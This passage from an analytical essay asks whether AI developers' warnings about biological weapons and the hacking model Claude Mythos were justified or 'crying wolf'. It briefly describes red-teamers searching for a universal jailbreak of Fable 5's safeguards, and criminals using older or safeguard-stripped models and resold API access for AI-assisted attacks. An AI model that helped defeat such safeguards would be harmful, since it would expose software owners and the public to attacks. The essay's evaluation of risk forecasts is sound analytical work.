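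It was reasonable to raise the alarm in 2023 if Anthropic's research showed what Amodei said it did. The forecast's time horizon and written condition were clear, but "substantial" could mean 10% or 60%. Amodei called the forecast a "straightforward extrapolation" without publishing the data points behind it. The forecast was well founded if Anthropic had tested several generations of models and each had supplied more of the missing steps, but closer to a guess if it had tested only one or two. Amodei also reported that officials who saw the results found them "disquieting", but this is his own account of their reaction.

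The best evidence now would be a controlled study in which some volunteers attempt harmless versions of the difficult steps with an unprotected model and others attempt them without one. If the model made no difference even in 2026, the forecast was too pessimistic. A large difference would support the forecast even though nobody has been attacked. Testing models with weaker safeguards would also help, because Anthropic's precautions make the absence of attacks after 2025 less informative.

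### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software could use it to find and fix flaws in their systems. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

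Anthropic worried about other developers' models as well as its own. It predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences for economies and national security "could be severe".

Someone judging by outcomes would have reached opposite verdicts in June and November. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, another Mythos-class model, to the general public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) noted in a photo caption that Anthropic had "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release". That account suggested that the company had either exaggerated the danger or failed to stand by its warning. Then on 24 November Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, and the warning would have seemed correct.

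Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to release models of this class to everyone, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. The June verdict leaves out this condition, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also mentions. When Fable 5 detects a request about hacking, it passes the request to a weaker model. According to Anthropic, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards, and found none, although the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a short test. The release was therefore consistent with the warning. Critics can still fairly ask whether nine weeks was long enough to be sure of the safeguards, since Anthropic itself decided whether its condition had been met.

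The November verdict calls for as much caution. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) attributes the rise to hacking frameworks, software that lets an AI model plan and carry out an attack. Security professionals originally developed these tools to test their own defences. Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", meaning models that anybody can download or unauthorised access to commercial ones. It also quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, who told a hacking conference in November that older models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, had worked well enough for many attackers. One attacker gave an AI only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a well-known type of database flaw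 at a healthcare organisation in Argentina.

These attacks differ from the ones Anthropic had described. The company was alarmed because Mythos could discover flaws that experts had missed for decades. Martin reports that the NCSC found attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, that their tools gave them no new capability, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The rise better fits a forecast the NCSC made before Anthropic announced Mythos. It predicted that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and that attacks on systems without the latest security updates would increase.

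Some evidence does support Anthropic. In July, researchers told Axios that downloadable models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' models, and that criminals could buy models with their safeguards removed (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). On 1 December the NCSC reported "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved AISI's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Both reports are relevant to the prediction that such abilities would spread or grow, but neither shows that these abilities have caused severe harm.

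Suppose a marked rise in attacks was 90% likely if Anthropic's warning was sound, and 70% likely even if it was exaggerated, because cheap tools were improving anyway. An undecided person who saw such a rise should then raise the probability that the warning was sound from 50% to only 56%. A wave of attacks on previously unknown flaws, using a model as capable as Mythos, would have been much stronger evidence.

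Even the lack of such a wave is hard to interpret. The frameworks the NCSC described are noisy and easy to detect, but a more capable attacker might leave fewer traces. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) explains that investigators often cannot prove that an attacker used AI, and estimates that there are more AI-assisted attacks than security companies can document. The restriction may also have prevented attacks, if partners fixed flaws before anyone could exploit them.

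This was the best supported of the three warnings on the evidence available in April. Anthropic reported thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and one in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. The developers had already fixed both. Mythos Preview later succeeded in AISI's simulated network attack, which independently supported the warning. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote on the day of the announcement that "the security risks really are credible here" and that the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

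Anthropic also handled its secret evidence well. For many flaws that were still open to attack, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a document but reveals nothing about its contents. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. Developers could use the same method to date other private evidence, such as test results or the probabilities staff gave before a warning.

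The wording was much weaker than the evidence. Anthropic gave no probability, and neither "not be long" nor "could be severe" can be checked on any particular date. It also said little about the precautions' possible downsides. By November, according to Johnson, American policymakers were worried about outages that seemed to result partly from the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. Any assessment of whether a faster search for flaws was worthwhile should count those outages.

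Several kinds of private evidence could change this verdict. If most of the thousands of flaws turned out to be trivial or impossible to exploit, that would mean Anthropic exaggerated. The partners' records would show how many serious flaws they fixed and whether attackers later tried to use them. The companies whose access criminals resold may know which models were used, which would show whether any of the autumn's attacks relied on the newest ones. Internal documents might show that Anthropic restricted Mythos for some other reason, such as a shortage of computing power.

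Days after the June release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both off for everybody. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Anthropic later restored access. Outsiders cannot tell from the order or its withdrawal whether this warning was justified, because the government had not stated its evidence.

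### Did they cry wolf?

Critics often say that AI safety advocates have cried wolf. The columnist Kevin Roose said during a panel discussion in late 2024 that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing new systems and the world didn't end. To test the charge, we need to look for definite predictions that failed. We apply this test in the table to the statements discussed here and to the March 2023 open letter that Serazio recalled.

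| Statement | What it claimed | Probability | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | People could use models like GPT-2 for spam, fake news and impersonation | None | None | Never resolvable; no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 |
| Open letter, March 2023 | AI poses "profound risks to society and humanity" | None | None | Never resolvable |
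| Amodei, July 2023 | Unprotected AI could supply every missing step for a biological weapon | "Substantial" | July 2026 | Deadline passed, but no public test |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Tests had not settled whether Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards | Does not apply | Does not apply | A report on tests, not a forecast |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Mythos-level hacking ability will spread, and the results could be severe | None for severe harm | "Not be long" | Some evidence of spread; severity unresolved |

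None of the five warnings is a false alarm as defined here, because none has clearly resolved without the harm occurring. The charge of crying wolf therefore fails for these warnings, and it certainly fails in its original sense, since nothing here shows that any of the speakers knew there was no danger.

Three of the five warnings escape refutation mainly because they give no probability and no usable deadline, and for the same reason they could never earn any credit. If OpenAI had said in 2019 that there was a 20% chance of a major GPT-2 spam campaign within a year of full release, we could now say whether it happened. Critics who hear such alarms every year are right to complain that they are vague, even if they are wrong to count each one as a failed prediction.

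Some of the predictions that supposedly failed were never made. Neither OpenAI in 2019 nor Anthropic in 2026 used the words "too dangerous to release" in its announcement, but journalists attached the phrase to both. When each company later released a model, the phrase made it look as if the company had retracted a claim. But speakers are also partly to blame. Amodei left out the condition about guardrails at the hearing, which probably had a much larger audience than the written testimony.

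The 2023 letter asked for a pause in training the most powerful models. Somebody could support that because of a 5% risk of disaster, but critics also tend to treat a demand for regulation as a prediction that disaster will happen. Still, people who propose a costly rule imply that the risk is high enough to justify it, so critics can fairly ask what probability they had in mind and whether the evidence supported it. In 2023, for example, The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, proposed strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, although Meta had already published a model above that level.

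The NCSC has given a clearer warning. According to Martin, it said in its November annual report that criminals were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. This gives an event, a deadline and an approximate probability. Investigators may find it hard to prove that the malware used AI, but the forecast can turn out wrong in a way that OpenAI's and Anthropic's cannot.

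### Three related cases

These cases are almost no evidence of whether AI developers are calibrated, since none of the statements came with a numerical probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each warning meant a 20% chance of serious harm and a sceptic put the chance at 5%. If we start by treating the two figures as equally likely to be right and count all three cases as non-events, the probability that the warners' figure is right falls from 50% to 37%. If we instead count the autumn attacks as the harm that Anthropic warned about, the probability rises to 74%, so the result depends mostly on how we classify one ambiguous case.

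Both figures also wrongly assume that the cases are independent. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, gave the 2023 testimony and was running Anthropic when it made the decisions of 2025 and 2026. All three warnings depend on how quickly language models improve and how easily criminals can use them. If the correlation between each pair is 0.3, the effective sample size is about 1.9, far too small for any test of calibration.

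The three cases are not a random sample either. People remember them because the companies did something dramatic and the press covered it. A proper test of OpenAI or Anthropic would have to include the company's forgotten warnings and every model it released without a warning.
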